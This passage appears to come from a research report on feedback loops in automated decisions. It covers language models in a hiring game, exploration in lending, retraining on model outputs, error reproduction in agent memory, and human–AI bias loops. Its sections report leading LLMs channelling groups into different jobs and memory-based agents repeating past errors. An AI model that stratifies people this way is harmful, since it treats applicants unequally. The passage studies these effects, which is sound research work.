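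A second experiment with 2,005 participants found a smaller effect, with gaps of 32 points for choosers and 22 for those who met people at random. Participants who only watched another person's choices and results had a gap of 35 points. The bias therefore comes from the uneven sample and not from the act of choosing, so anyone who learns from a record of uneven choices can pick it up, even if someone else made those choices.

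*Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes with Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025) turned the game into a hiring task. Participants filled 40 vacancies drawn from a list of 20 jobs, choosing each time among four applicants, one from each group. The jobs fell into four classes according to whether Americans see the people who do them as competent, warm, both or neither. For example, Americans see doctors as both, and lawyers as competent but less warm. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job. Participants who made their own choices tended to assign different groups to different classes of job. When they later recommended people from a pool of 400 new applicants, their choices were about as uneven as during the game.

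### Language models in the hiring game

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play the hiring game. Each model acted as a consultant to the city's mayor. In each round, it read the vacancy, named a group and learned whether the hire had earned a point, with the earlier rounds still in its context. The researchers ran the 40-round game 30 times for each combination of model and prompt type, shuffling the order of the jobs.

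Their main measure, the stratification index, is based on entropy, which describes how evenly a group's hires are spread across the four classes of job. If p_j is the share of a group's hires that fall in class j, the group's entropy is

H = −Σ p_j·log₂(p_j)

An even spread has an entropy of 2 and a group with all its hires in one class has an entropy of 0. The index is the average shortfall from an even spread:

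SI = 2 − (average H over the four groups), averaged over all runs

A group that gets eight jobs contributes 2 to the average if all eight are in one class, 1 if they are split evenly between two classes, and 0 if they are split evenly among all four. Even random assignment scores above zero, because ten or so hires rarely divide evenly into four classes.

| Who or what assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
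|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.89 |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

If each group had one main class of job and its other hires were spread evenly over the remaining three, the human score would mean that just over three quarters of a group's hires were in its main class, and the models' average would mean about 90%. The index measures only how strongly groups are channelled into different classes of job. An agent that gave every vacancy to the Tufa would score close to 0, because the Tufa would hold jobs of every class.

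A single failure could have lasting effects. Tech Brew, a technology news site, describes a model whose choice of doctor did not work out. The model then avoided hiring anyone from that person's group as a doctor and gave them jobs as janitors.

Newer and larger models stratified more than older and smaller ones in all six model families that Wu and colleagues compared. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, whose assignments were about as even as random ones. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test of social bias in single answers, tended to do worse in the game. Wu and colleagues suggest that a more capable model draws stronger conclusions from earlier outcomes and so explores less. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and it is unclear whether the trend has continued in the leading models of late 2026.

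### Whether the models learned the bias during the game

A model might associate the name "Tufa" with certain jobs before it sees any results. Wu and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much a group's jobs differed from one run to the next, on a scale where 0 means the jobs were the same every time. The average was 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people, so a group whose members worked as doctors in one run often had other jobs in another. This suggests most of the pattern came from chance results within each run.

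A second check is less convincing. The researchers gave each model 400 separate vacancies with no history, and the index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. Because these figures are below the 0.25 for random assignment, they concluded that the models had no initial associations. But the 0.25 comes from games of 40 hires. Random assignment of 400 jobs would score only about 0.02, since chance differences even out in a larger sample. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score, 0.23, when it answered directly, and under the same prompt its pattern varied least between runs, at 0.30. Some of its very high stratification may therefore reflect preferences it already had.

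With real groups, existing associations affect the results. When the researchers used White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and jobs that people stereotypically link to each group, the index for two models was between 1.21 and 1.52. Variation between runs fell to 0.14–0.30, so the models mostly repeated the same pattern.

The two kinds of bias have different effects across many employers. If a thousand employers each ran a separate agent and every agent formed its own preferences by chance, different groups would benefit at different firms, and the hires could look fair in an audit that combined them. This is the pooling problem described earlier for hiring software. A shared stereotype would instead disadvantage the same group at almost every firm.

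### Attempts to reduce stratification

Wu and colleagues tried many ways to make the models explore more. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced stratification in most of the leading models, but often not by a statistically significant amount. Raising the temperature to 1.5, which makes a model's choice of words more random, made no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen 2.5 72B's score improved, but only to 0.91, still above the human score.

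The effect also appeared outside the hiring scenario. The average index was 1.13 when the models assigned refugees to Canadian cities and 1.26 when they assigned conscripts to military camps, although neither setting awarded points. Two models that worked as agents, making each assignment with a tool, scored 1.11 and 1.42.

Lowering every applicant's chance of success from 90% to 10% helped more, because repeated failure gives a model a reason to try other groups. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 with step-by-step reasoning but stayed at 1.23 without it. GPT-4o answering directly was one of only two combinations of model and prompt that were more even than random assignment. The researchers then gave GPT-4o more realistic success rates, from 6 to 87%, based on its own estimates of how many people could do each job. Its index rose again, to 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 with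 reasoning.

More information about each candidate also helped, because a model could attribute success or failure to something other than the group. In the refugee task, adding both age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42, even though these details had nothing to do with success. Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.7 with the extra information.

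The last set of changes affected the instructions. One version asked the model to be fair, another described it as an assistant that values equality and fairness, and a third said that the city valued diversity. These appeals sometimes reduced stratification, but much less than a fourth version, in which the mayor paid a bonus for variety. If n is the number of people from the same group already hired for that class of job, the bonus for the next one is

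1/(1 + n)

The first Tufa hired for a job like doctor earns a bonus of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, on top of the point for a successful hire. With this bonus, almost every combination of model and prompt had a lower index than both random assignment and people playing for the same bonus. Gemini was the exception and remained biased.

In a further experiment with 807 participants, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske found that the bonus also made people's hiring much more even. It closed over three quarters of the gap in evenness between free choice and random assignment.

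### What the variety bonus pays for

The success of the bonus is less impressive than it looks, because the bonus pays for nearly the same thing that the index measures. Suppose there are ten vacancies in each class of job. If all ten go to one group, the bonuses add up to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 2.9

If two groups get three jobs each and the other two get two each, the bonuses add up to 6.7. Over 40 rounds, the even allocation earns 26.7 in bonuses and the stratified one earns 11.7. Both earn an average of 36 points from successful hires, since every applicant has the same 90% chance of success.

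A model that can follow the payment rule will therefore spread each class of job evenly, whatever it believes about the groups. A perfectly even allocation has an index of at most 0.03, so a model can beat random assignment just by counting carefully. The result is good evidence for Wu and colleagues' interpretation that models respond more reliably to a stated incentive than to a general appeal to fairness, but weaker evidence that the bonus corrects mistaken beliefs. A better test of whether it does would remove the bonus after 40 rounds and check whether the model continued to treat the groups equally.

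The bonus can also do harm when groups really differ. Wu and colleagues tested a version in which each group was best suited to one class of job and found that the bonus can reduce the number of successful hires by penalising correct choices. They think it is hard to know in advance whether a situation needs such a bonus.

An agent that already knows which group is best gives up a substantial number of successes to earn the bonus, while one that doesn't know gives up few if any. Suppose the four groups have success rates of 90, 85, 80 and 75% in a class of job, with a different group doing best in each class. An agent that knew these rates and ignored the bonus would always hire the best group and average 36 successes in 40 rounds. If it also tried to earn the bonus, it would do best by giving three jobs in each class to each of the top two groups and two to each of the others, for an average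 of 33.4 successes. An agent that had settled on one group per class by chance would average only 33, even without trying to earn the bonus.

### Whether stratification is a mistake

When every applicant has the same chance of success, the agent can expect 36 successes whether it spreads the jobs evenly or stratifies by hiring only the Tufa as doctors. An agent that already succeeds 90% of the time also has little to gain from exploring, because another group could raise its success rate by at most ten percentage points. If the agent's instructions are to make good hires, its behaviour need not be an error of reasoning.

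The test with a 10% success rate partly supports this view, since most models explored more when their choices kept failing. Wu and colleagues also tested whether models explore enough when exploring would be worthwhile, using the success rates of 90, 85, 80 and 75% from the example above. After the game, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was best at each kind of job. The models named the right group 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

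The small number of rounds partly explains that failure. An agent that divided 40 rounds evenly among the groups would see each group only two or three times in each class of job, and it would identify the best group only about a third of the time. With 80 rounds, an even explorer would be right about 39% of the time, but the models were right only 26.2% of the time, although they were told from the start that they had 80 rounds. This suggests that they explore too little even to do well at the task.

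The applicants are worse off in either case. Because 90% of every group would succeed, both demographic parity and equal opportunity require the agent to hire from every group at the same rate for each kind of job. An agent that reserves the doctors' jobs for one group violates both, even if its choices are sensible for the employer. The agent has no reason to correct this unless its objective includes fairness or someone changes how it explores.

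### Exploring where the data are thin

A variety bonus depends on how many people from a group already have a certain kind of job. A lender or employer could instead explore where its predictions are uncertain. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, argue that uncertainty often falls unequally on different groups, since an agent has less data about people it has excluded in the past. They distinguish six kinds:

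- Desired-state uncertainty is about how much of the existing inequality the lender should try to correct.
- Representation uncertainty is about how far the people in the data differ from the population.
- Measurement uncertainty is about how well the recorded features capture what the lender wants to know.
- Model uncertainty is about whether a different model would lead to better decisions.
- Prediction uncertainty is about how precise the estimate is for a particular applicant.
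- Feedback uncertainty is about what refused applicants would have done with a loan.

Exploration mainly addresses the last three. Making more loans cannot determine how much inequality is acceptable, and it will not fix a credit score that measures one group badly.

One of the rules that Lee and colleagues describe gives applicants the benefit of the doubt. If p is the predicted chance of repayment and Δ is half the width of its confidence interval, the lender approves the loan when

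p + Δ > threshold

Bandit researchers call this approach an upper confidence bound. The lender from the previous section requires an 80% chance of repayment and predicts 70% for group B, whose true rate is 85%. If the estimate comes from 50 past loans, its 95% confidence interval extends about 13 points either side. The upper limit of 83% is above the required 80%, so the lender makes more loans to group B. After another 100 loans, of which about 85 are repaid, the lender's estimate reaches 80%. If the true rate had been 70%, the interval would have narrowed around that figure and the lender would have stopped lending to the group.

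But suppose the 70% comes from 400 loans in records that wrongly list some repayments as defaults. Then Δ is only 4.5 points and the upper limit is below 80%, so the lender never finds out that the estimate is wrong. This kind of exploration corrects an estimate based on too little data, but not one based on plenty of inaccurate data.

The same rule could apply to hiring. A candidate with an unusual background may have a lower predicted chance of success than a conventional one, but a much wider range of plausible values. An employer that considers the upper end of the range will interview some of these candidates and learn from the results. The boost a candidate gets depends on the prediction's uncertainty, not directly on the candidate's group, so Lee and colleagues distinguish it from affirmative action. It will still help a group more often if the employer has less data about its members.

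### Simulated lending with exploration

Lee and colleagues tested several strategies on artificial loan applications, because only artificial data show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender began with complete outcomes for one quarter and then updated its model over nine more. Under three of the strategies, the lender made exploratory loans each quarter to applicants who fell between clear acceptance and clear rejection. It chose these applicants at random under the first, favoured those with a higher predicted chance of repayment under the second, and chose among those whose confidence intervals included the threshold under the third.

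The exploration strategies performed much like each other and like ordinary lending. A different method did better in the simulations where one group's recorded repayments were worse than its true ones. It trained the model to account for profits the lender might have missed by refusing people, without making any exploratory loans. This narrowed the gap in approval rates with little or no loss of profit. When the data contained no bias, the method earned slightly less.

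The method's success may owe something to the way it counts missed profits. Write g for the gain from a repaid loan and l for the loss from a default. For each refused applicant, the training formula adds a term that includes

p·g − (1 − p)·l

This value rises with the predicted chance of repayment, p, so training tends to raise predictions for refused applicants whether or not they would repay. This optimism helps when the records are too pessimistic about a group, as they were in these simulations, but it could hurt the lender and borrowers when the records are accurate. Under the paper's general definition of utility, which has the opposite sign, refusing a good borrower is a loss.

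Lee and colleagues present the simulations as illustrations, not as a test of methods ready for use. Their results support the idea that ignoring refused applicants can be costly, but provide little evidence that a small amount of exploration fixes the problem within ten quarters. Exploration can be slow to improve results. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kilbertus and colleagues in which strategies with random exploration did not overtake a fixed rule until the 50th round of decisions. If each round lasted a quarter, that would take more than twelve years.

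### Legal objections to random decisions

An online shop can show random products without much harm, but a lender that explores at random may treat two people with identical finances differently. Lee and colleagues warn that this could violate European non-discrimination law, depending on the context and on whom a court accepts as a fair comparison. The policy might also refuse someone its model predicts will repay. The lender may not be able to defend such decisions by arguing that the policy will treat groups more equally in later years, since the law can hold it liable for each decision.

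They see the greatest risk in three situations: when a single decision has a large effect on someone's life, when similar people have a strong claim to similar treatment, and when there are too few decisions for the agent to learn much from exploring. Employment, criminal justice and essential financial services can involve all three. US fair lending law has traditionally examined the information that goes into a model, which is less useful when the same information can lead to different decisions. Customers may also object. Research that Lee and colleagues cite found that how fair people consider a random procedure depends partly on how familiar they are with it.

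Some designs avoid part of the problem. Kilbertus and colleagues proposed a policy that approves everyone the model rates as a good risk and randomises only among the rest. Nobody who would have received a loan under the ordinary rule loses it, unless the exploratory loans use up a fixed budget. The upper confidence bound involves no randomness, so two applicants with the same features get the same answer, though their answers may differ if the model is updated between their applications.

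These designs do not settle whether a lender may give people extra chances because it knows little about them. Lee and colleagues consider the legal status of such systems in credit and insurance unclear and do not claim that their own methods would comply with the law. The existing alternative, a fixed rule, treats identical applicants identically, but it is not neutral either, because it can keep refusing a creditworthy group for years.

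## When an agent's past outputs become its training data or memory

A lender can use exploration to obtain outcomes that its records lack. Other systems fill such gaps with their own predictions. Suppose a website's model tags photographs automatically and labels some women doctors as nurses. Users post the photographs with the wrong tags, and the company later collects tagged photographs from the web to train its next model. Selective feedback would leave these cases out of the training data, but here the data include them with wrong labels, and nothing distinguishes the model's guesses from tags that people wrote.

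### Choosing the likeliest label or sampling

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) uses a similar example to explain when retraining makes a bias worse. Suppose 60% of the women in a set of hospital photographs are nurses and 40% are doctors, and nothing in the images distinguishes the nurses from the doctors. A well-trained model gives every photograph a 60% probability of showing a nurse. The effect on the next model depends on how this model turns that probability into a label.

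If a model assigns every new photograph a 60% chance of showing a nurse and a 40% chance of showing a doctor, and always chooses the more likely label, it tags them all "nurse". A second model trained only on these tags has no examples labeled "doctor", so one round has turned a 60/40 split into 100/0.

If the model samples instead, it tags each photograph "nurse" with a probability of 60% and "doctor" with 40%. This keeps the split at 60/40 on average, but it mislabels 48% of the photographs, compared with 40% when the model always picks the most likely label.

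The share of nurses stays the same only on average. In a sample of 1,000 tags, it has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and the next model starts from the share in that sample. As with the urn of crime records, nothing returns the share to its original value. If each model trains only on the latest 1,000 tags, the standard deviation grows to about 15 points after 100 rounds. Also training on the older tags slows this drift.

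Labels from people pull the share of nurses back toward 60%. Suppose people correctly tag half of the new photographs in every round and the model tags the rest. If the model samples its labels, the data tend to return to 60% nurses after any chance deviation. If it always picks the likeliest label, it still tags every ambiguous photograph "nurse", and the data settle at 80% nurses, halfway between the 60% in people's labels and the 100% in the model's.

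### A limit on how far the bias can grow

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit for this kind of loop. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. Let δ be the calibration error, the most by which training can move the bias in a model's outputs away from the bias in its training data. However many rounds pass, the bias in the outputs differs from the bias in the original human data by at most

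(m + k)/m · δ

The recurrence from the first section gives the same figure. Let d(t) be the excess bias in the model's outputs in round t, and suppose for simplicity that each model trains only on the latest round. The model's labels make up a share k/(m + k) of that data, and training adds at most δ:

d(t+1) = k/(m + k) · d(t) + δ

The loop gain is k/(m + k), so the excess settles at δ/(1 − k/(m + k)), which equals the limit above. The limit is 2δ if the model supplies half of the new labels and 5δ if it supplies 80%. Without any human labels, there is no limit. The proof assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same and that δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

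Sampling keeps δ small as long as the model's probabilities are accurate. Some classifiers that always choose the likeliest label also have a small δ, because a model that fits its training data perfectly, including the ambiguous cases, tends to reproduce the same mix of labels on new ambiguous cases. Taori and Hashimoto tested such a classifier on a set of images, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, its share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 points. Its accuracy improved because the dataset was ten times larger.

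A second test started with a large δ. In photographs of activities such as cooking, where about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled 90% as women. With a δ of 20 points, the limit is useless, because 70 plus five times 20 is more than 100%. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97% as women, so the feedback loop added 7 points to the 20 from initial training. In activities where men were the majority, its predictions shifted toward men.

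The third test used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences. Beam search, which looks for the most likely whole sentence, produced repetitive text full of quotation marks. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7, beyond the predicted limit. With sampling, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The share of toxic completions fell from 14.5% to 11.5% under beam search, so such a loop can also reduce an undesirable trait.

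### Chains of models and the loss of minorities

When a model generates whole examples and not just labels, a small group can disappear from the data. If 1% of the images in a collection show members of a group, a random sample of 100 images has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that learns only from that sample has no examples of the group to learn from, and neither do later models trained only on its output.

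Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, measured this loss in chains of image generators, each trained on its predecessor's images. They also trained a chain of classifiers on the generated images, each taking its labels from the one before. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the smaller gender group's share of the generated images fell to 0% within ten generations. The classifiers' accuracy fell by 15%, though it had been low from the start. On FairFace, a more balanced collection, the images deteriorated badly but the groups kept their shares. Wyllie and colleagues found it hard to predict which group would dominate.

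Wrong labels alone also made the classifiers worse. When the images came from one fixed generator and only the classifiers formed a chain, accuracy on two sets of coloured digits fell by 10 to 15% over 40 generations. On one set, the demographic parity gap between groups grew by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor could easily miss this, because each classifier was nearly 100% accurate and had almost no difference in error rates between groups when judged against its predecessor's labels.

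The proposed repair, STAR, draws more examples than a training batch needs and fills equal quotas for every combination of group and label. For a batch of 100 with two groups and two labels, it might draw 125 examples and aim for 25 of each combination. If the pool contains only 10 of one combination, STAR takes all 10 and fills the remaining places at random.

STAR reduced the gaps between groups in three of the four datasets when only the classifiers formed a chain. It did not help on FairFace, where the generator produced too few usable faces from most racial groups to fill the quotas. In chains of generators, applying STAR to the generators usually preserved more of the minority than applying it to the classifiers. But STAR selects rare examples more often, which exposes them to more rounds of mislabelling and copying. Mixing in real data was simpler, and when half of the training data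 were real, the decline was much slower and STAR made less difference.

These experiments used small image models, and most of them removed real data entirely, which is the worst case. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested the same idea on a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human biographies covering 28 professions. For five rounds, the model then wrote new endings for the biographies and was trained on the results. To measure bias, they had the model identify people's professions from real biographies and compared its success rates for men and women (the equal opportunity gap). Their combined score for this gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The model became worse at recognising male nurses relative to female nurses, and female professors relative to male professors.

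Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6 over the same rounds. This is less reassuring than it looks, because it was measured on each round's own training data, and a model's own writing is easy for it to predict. The paper argues that bias grows before other abilities decline. The first round supports this, because the gap score rose by 2.7 while the score on a general knowledge test barely moved. But by the fifth round the test score had dropped from 42% to 32%, so the two problems largely grew together.

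With a second method, in which the model wrote each biography from scratch after seeing three human examples, the gap score peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, as overall accuracy on professions also fell. When every round retrained an earlier version of the model instead of the latest one, the score ended at 17.9 with the first method and 18.9 with the second. These results come from one very small model, and they are better evidence of a risk of amplification than of any particular rate of growth.

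### Errors stored in an agent's memory

An LLM agent can repeat its past mistakes without retraining. Many agents save finished cases in a memory outside the model, then retrieve the most similar ones as examples for a new task. An error in a saved case can therefore affect later tasks, unlike the single-task errors discussed earlier.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents that mostly used GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved case, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output, whether or not the old output was right. The share of tasks each agent completed correctly depended on what went into its memory:

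| Cases added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving every case led to worse results than saving none. Results were best when cases were checked against the correct answer, which a working agent seldom has. Deleting old cases that had led to poor results also helped when the check was accurate, but when the language model did the checking, deletion lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%.

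Xiong and colleagues did not compare groups of people, but their results suggest how a checker could create a disparity. Return to the agent that processes benefit claims, and suppose it retrieves one past case per claim, always from the same group because the documents look alike. It makes an error on 5% of claims after retrieving a correct case and on 65% after retrieving a wrong one, for both groups. If the checker keeps a fraction c of wrong cases out of memory and admits every correct one, the long-run error rate w satisfies

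w = 0.05 + 0.6 · w(1 − c)/(1 − cw)

The fraction on the right is the share of saved cases that are wrong. With no checker, w is 12.5%. If the checker catches 80% of errors in group A's claims but only 20% in group B's, the rates settle at 5.7% for group A and 9.8% for group B. The agent started out equally accurate for both groups, so the checker causes the whole difference.

Some agents also distil past cases into general rules, which gives errors another way to persist. An agent in the hiring game from the previous section might see one Aima doctor fail and save the rule "do not hire Aima as doctors". Its later records would then contain no Aima doctors. Even if someone deleted the rule, the agent might look through those records, notice that every successful doctor came from another group and write the rule again.

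Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". They propose keeping the records but writing fresh guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards. With Llama-4-Scout, an agent using this method completed 54.7% of simulated household tasks, compared with 26.7% when it saved its guidance for reuse. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Discarding the guidance also helped both models on a shopping task.

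The evidence that bad rules produce more bad rules is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if tasks that used it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings they examined, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But some rules may have been flagged because they were used on harder tasks, and their descendants would be used on the same tasks. Discarding the guidance doesn't completely break the loop, because its effects remain in the saved records. Like Xiong's group, Wang and colleagues measured success at tasks, not differences between groups of people.

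Memory and retraining can also form a single loop. *From Storage to Experience*, a 2026 survey of agent memory, describes systems that use fine-tuning to build saved experience into the model. After that, deleting a faulty case from memory would no longer be enough to remove its influence.

### People who learn from a biased system

Taori and Hashimoto's proof that labels from people limit bias assumes that those people don't change. Glickman and Sharot tested that assumption in experiments with 1,401 participants (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024).

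In one experiment, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers chose it 65.3% of the time. Another 50 people then did the task, first alone and then with the classifier's answer shown after they gave their own. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone. When they worked with the classifier, "more sad" made up 56.3% of their initial answers on average and 61.4% in the last of six blocks.

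The classifier's jump from 53% to 65% is a milder form of the 60/40 example. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it labelled every set "more sad", because it had nothing else to learn from and that label was slightly more likely to be right for any set. The participants' answers were 63% accurate, which put them between these extremes.

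Seeing other people's answers had little effect on participants' bias. When a further 50 participants saw answers from humans instead of the classifier, they chose "more sad" 51.5% of the time, about the same as before. They changed their answer in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those who saw the classifier's answers. Both the classifier's more biased answers and the "AI" label contributed to its larger effect. In the last block, people who saw the classifier's answers but believed they came from a person chose "more sad" 55.3% of the time, and people who saw human answers labelled as AI did so 54.6% of the time.

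Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produced White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. In another experiment, with 100 people, participants chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing these pictures. White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. It did not rise among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

Glickman and Sharot did not train a new classifier on the later participants' answers, so they observed only one pass through the loop. In that pass, the human bias doubled from about 3 points to 6, and it reached 11 in the last block. The bias might not keep growing at that rate. People who worked alone tended to correct their initial bias with practice, and the experiments did not establish how long the acquired bias lasts. The effect can also be beneficial. In another task, 120 people estimated the share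 of moving dots that went right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points shifted their estimates upward by 2 points.

When a company uses human reviewers to label data, collecting each judgement before showing the model's answer may not protect the labels from the model's bias. In both the face and dot tasks, people gave their own judgements first, and those judgements still became more biased as they saw more of the system's answers. Labels from reviewers who never see the model's answers would be safer. Asking reviewers whether the system has affected them is unlikely to reveal the problem, because participants in the dot task thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, although the two effects were equally large.

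## How people and populations change in response to decisions

In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people's judgements shifted after they saw a biased system's answers. An agent's decisions can also change people's finances, skills and interests, and whether they keep using the system. These effects change the people themselves, so they continue even if a company keeps perfect records. They correspond to the sampling, individual, feature and outcome loops in Pagan and colleagues' classification.

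### When more lending helps or harms a group

A borrower's credit score tends to rise after a repaid loan and fall after a default. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, used this to examine whether fairness rules help disadvantaged groups over time. In their simulations, the score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change from one loan is

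Δ = 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

The average change in a borrower's score is zero when p, their chance of repaying, is 2/3. A loan to someone with a 90% chance of repaying raises their score by 52.5 points on average, and a loan to someone with a 50% chance lowers it by 37.5.

If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, its expected profit is proportional to p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, where p is the probability of repayment. The lender therefore breaks even at 80%. Loans to people whose repayment probability is between 67% and 80% lose money for the lender but raise the borrowers' scores on average. A lender that cares only about profit won't make those loans, so its lending raises each group's average score by less than it could.

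Suppose group B has 100 members, and the lender starts with the safest and works down:

| Members | Chance of repayment | Score change per loan | Share of group with loans so far | Change in group's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +52.5 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 20 | 70% | +7.5 | 40% | +12 |
| 30 | 50% | −37.5 | 70% | +0.75 |
| 30 | 30% | −82.5 | 100% | −24 |

The group's average score rises most when 40% of its members receive loans. At 70% the gain has almost disappeared, and above about 71% the average score falls. Liu and colleagues call this relationship between the share of members who receive loans and the change in average score the outcome curve.

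A fairness rule changes the share of each group that a lender approves. Suppose group A has 80 members with a 90% chance of repaying, 10 with a 70% chance and 10 with a 50% chance. Without a rule, the lender approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Under demographic parity, it must approve both groups at the same rate, so it chooses the most profitable shared rate. That rate depends on the groups' sizes, because losses on group B reduce the lender's total profit less when group B is small.

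| Group B's share of applicants | Approval rate for B, demographic parity | Change in B's average score | Approval rate for B, equal opportunity | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | +12 | 40% | +12 |
| 20% | 70% | +0.75 | 70% | +0.75 |
| 10% | 80% | −7.5 | 70% | +0.75 |

With no rule, the change is +10.5 in every row. Both rules help group B slightly when it makes up 40% of applicants, although demographic parity does this partly by halving group A's approval rate. When group B makes up 20%, the lender approves so many of its applicants under either rule that the group's average score barely rises. At 10%, demographic parity lowers that average. Equal opportunity expands lending to group B less because it requires the lender to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in each group, and group B has fewer of them.

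Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can raise, lower or leave unchanged a group's average score, and that neither is better in every case. Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 30% of group B have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 5% chance, while 60% of group A have an 85% chance and the rest have a 70% chance. A profit-maximising lender approves 30% of group B and 60% of group A. These approvals include 89% of the people in group B who would repay, but only 65% of those in group A. If group B is a minority, the most profitable way to equalise these shares, as equal opportunity requires, is to cut group B's approval rate to about 22%.

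The team also applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity changed it about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even, and neither rule expanded lending enough to do harm.

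The scores and repayment rates in this test are real, but the changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a version of the same lending model in which the break-even chance of repayment is 50%. At that figure, lending to the third band in the first table would leave the average score unchanged. Liu and colleagues also assume that a refusal doesn't affect an applicant's score, and they follow borrowers for only one round. They show that fairness rules are more likely to help when the lender underestimates a group's ability to repay, because such a lender starts out lending that group too little.

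### When badly served users leave

A group can also shrink because its members give up on a system. For example, people whose accent a speech recogniser often misunderstands may stop using it, which leaves the company with fewer recordings of that accent for the next version. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model the number of users in group k as

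λ_k(t+1) = λ_k(t)·ν(R_k) + b_k

Here R_k is the group's average loss, a measure of how badly the model serves it. The function ν gives the share of users who stay when the loss is R_k, and b_k is the number of newcomers. The company trains each new model to minimise the average loss over its current users, so a shrinking group counts for less in the next round.

In one example, a model must choose a single number θ for everyone. Users in group A want −1, users in group B want 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance from θ to the number they want. The θ with the lowest average loss is the mean of what all users want. When the groups are equal in size, θ is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. The share of a group's users who stay each round is e^(−R), where R is the group's average loss, so 37% stay. With 1,000 newcomers per group each round, both groups remain at about 1,582 users.

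This balance is unstable. Suppose group A happens to gain a lead of 10 users. If θ stayed at 0, only 37% of the lead would survive to the next round. But retraining moves θ toward −1, so more of group A stays and more of group B leaves. For a small lead, this effect is twice as large as the lead itself before departures, so the loop gain is

g = e^(−1)·(1 + 2) ≈ 1.10

The lead grows to 11 users in the next round and to 27 after ten rounds. Eventually the model serves one group almost perfectly and the other very badly, although the groups started out equal.

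Hashimoto and colleagues found the same instability in a simulated classification task. The first model was accurate for both groups, and equal numbers of newcomers arrived in each, but small random differences built up. In most runs, the model's accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

Their remedy is to minimise the worst group's loss instead of the average. If 900 users want −1 and 100 want 1, minimising the average gives θ = −0.8, with a loss of 0.04 for the majority and 3.24 for the minority. Minimising the larger of the two losses gives θ = 0 and a loss of 1 for everyone. The minority's loss falls from 3.24 to 1, but the average loss rises from 0.36 to 1.

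Companies often don't know which group a user belongs to. The method therefore concentrates on whichever examples the model handles worst, by choosing θ to minimise

E[max(loss − η, 0)²]

This method, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, ignores examples whose loss is below the cutoff η. For each of the others, it counts the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds η. With η = 0.5 and θ = −0.8, only the minority's examples count, so training moves θ toward 1. If the company knows the smallest share of users that any group could have, it can choose η so that the method also limits that group's loss. In the simulated task, the method kept accuracy at about 80%.

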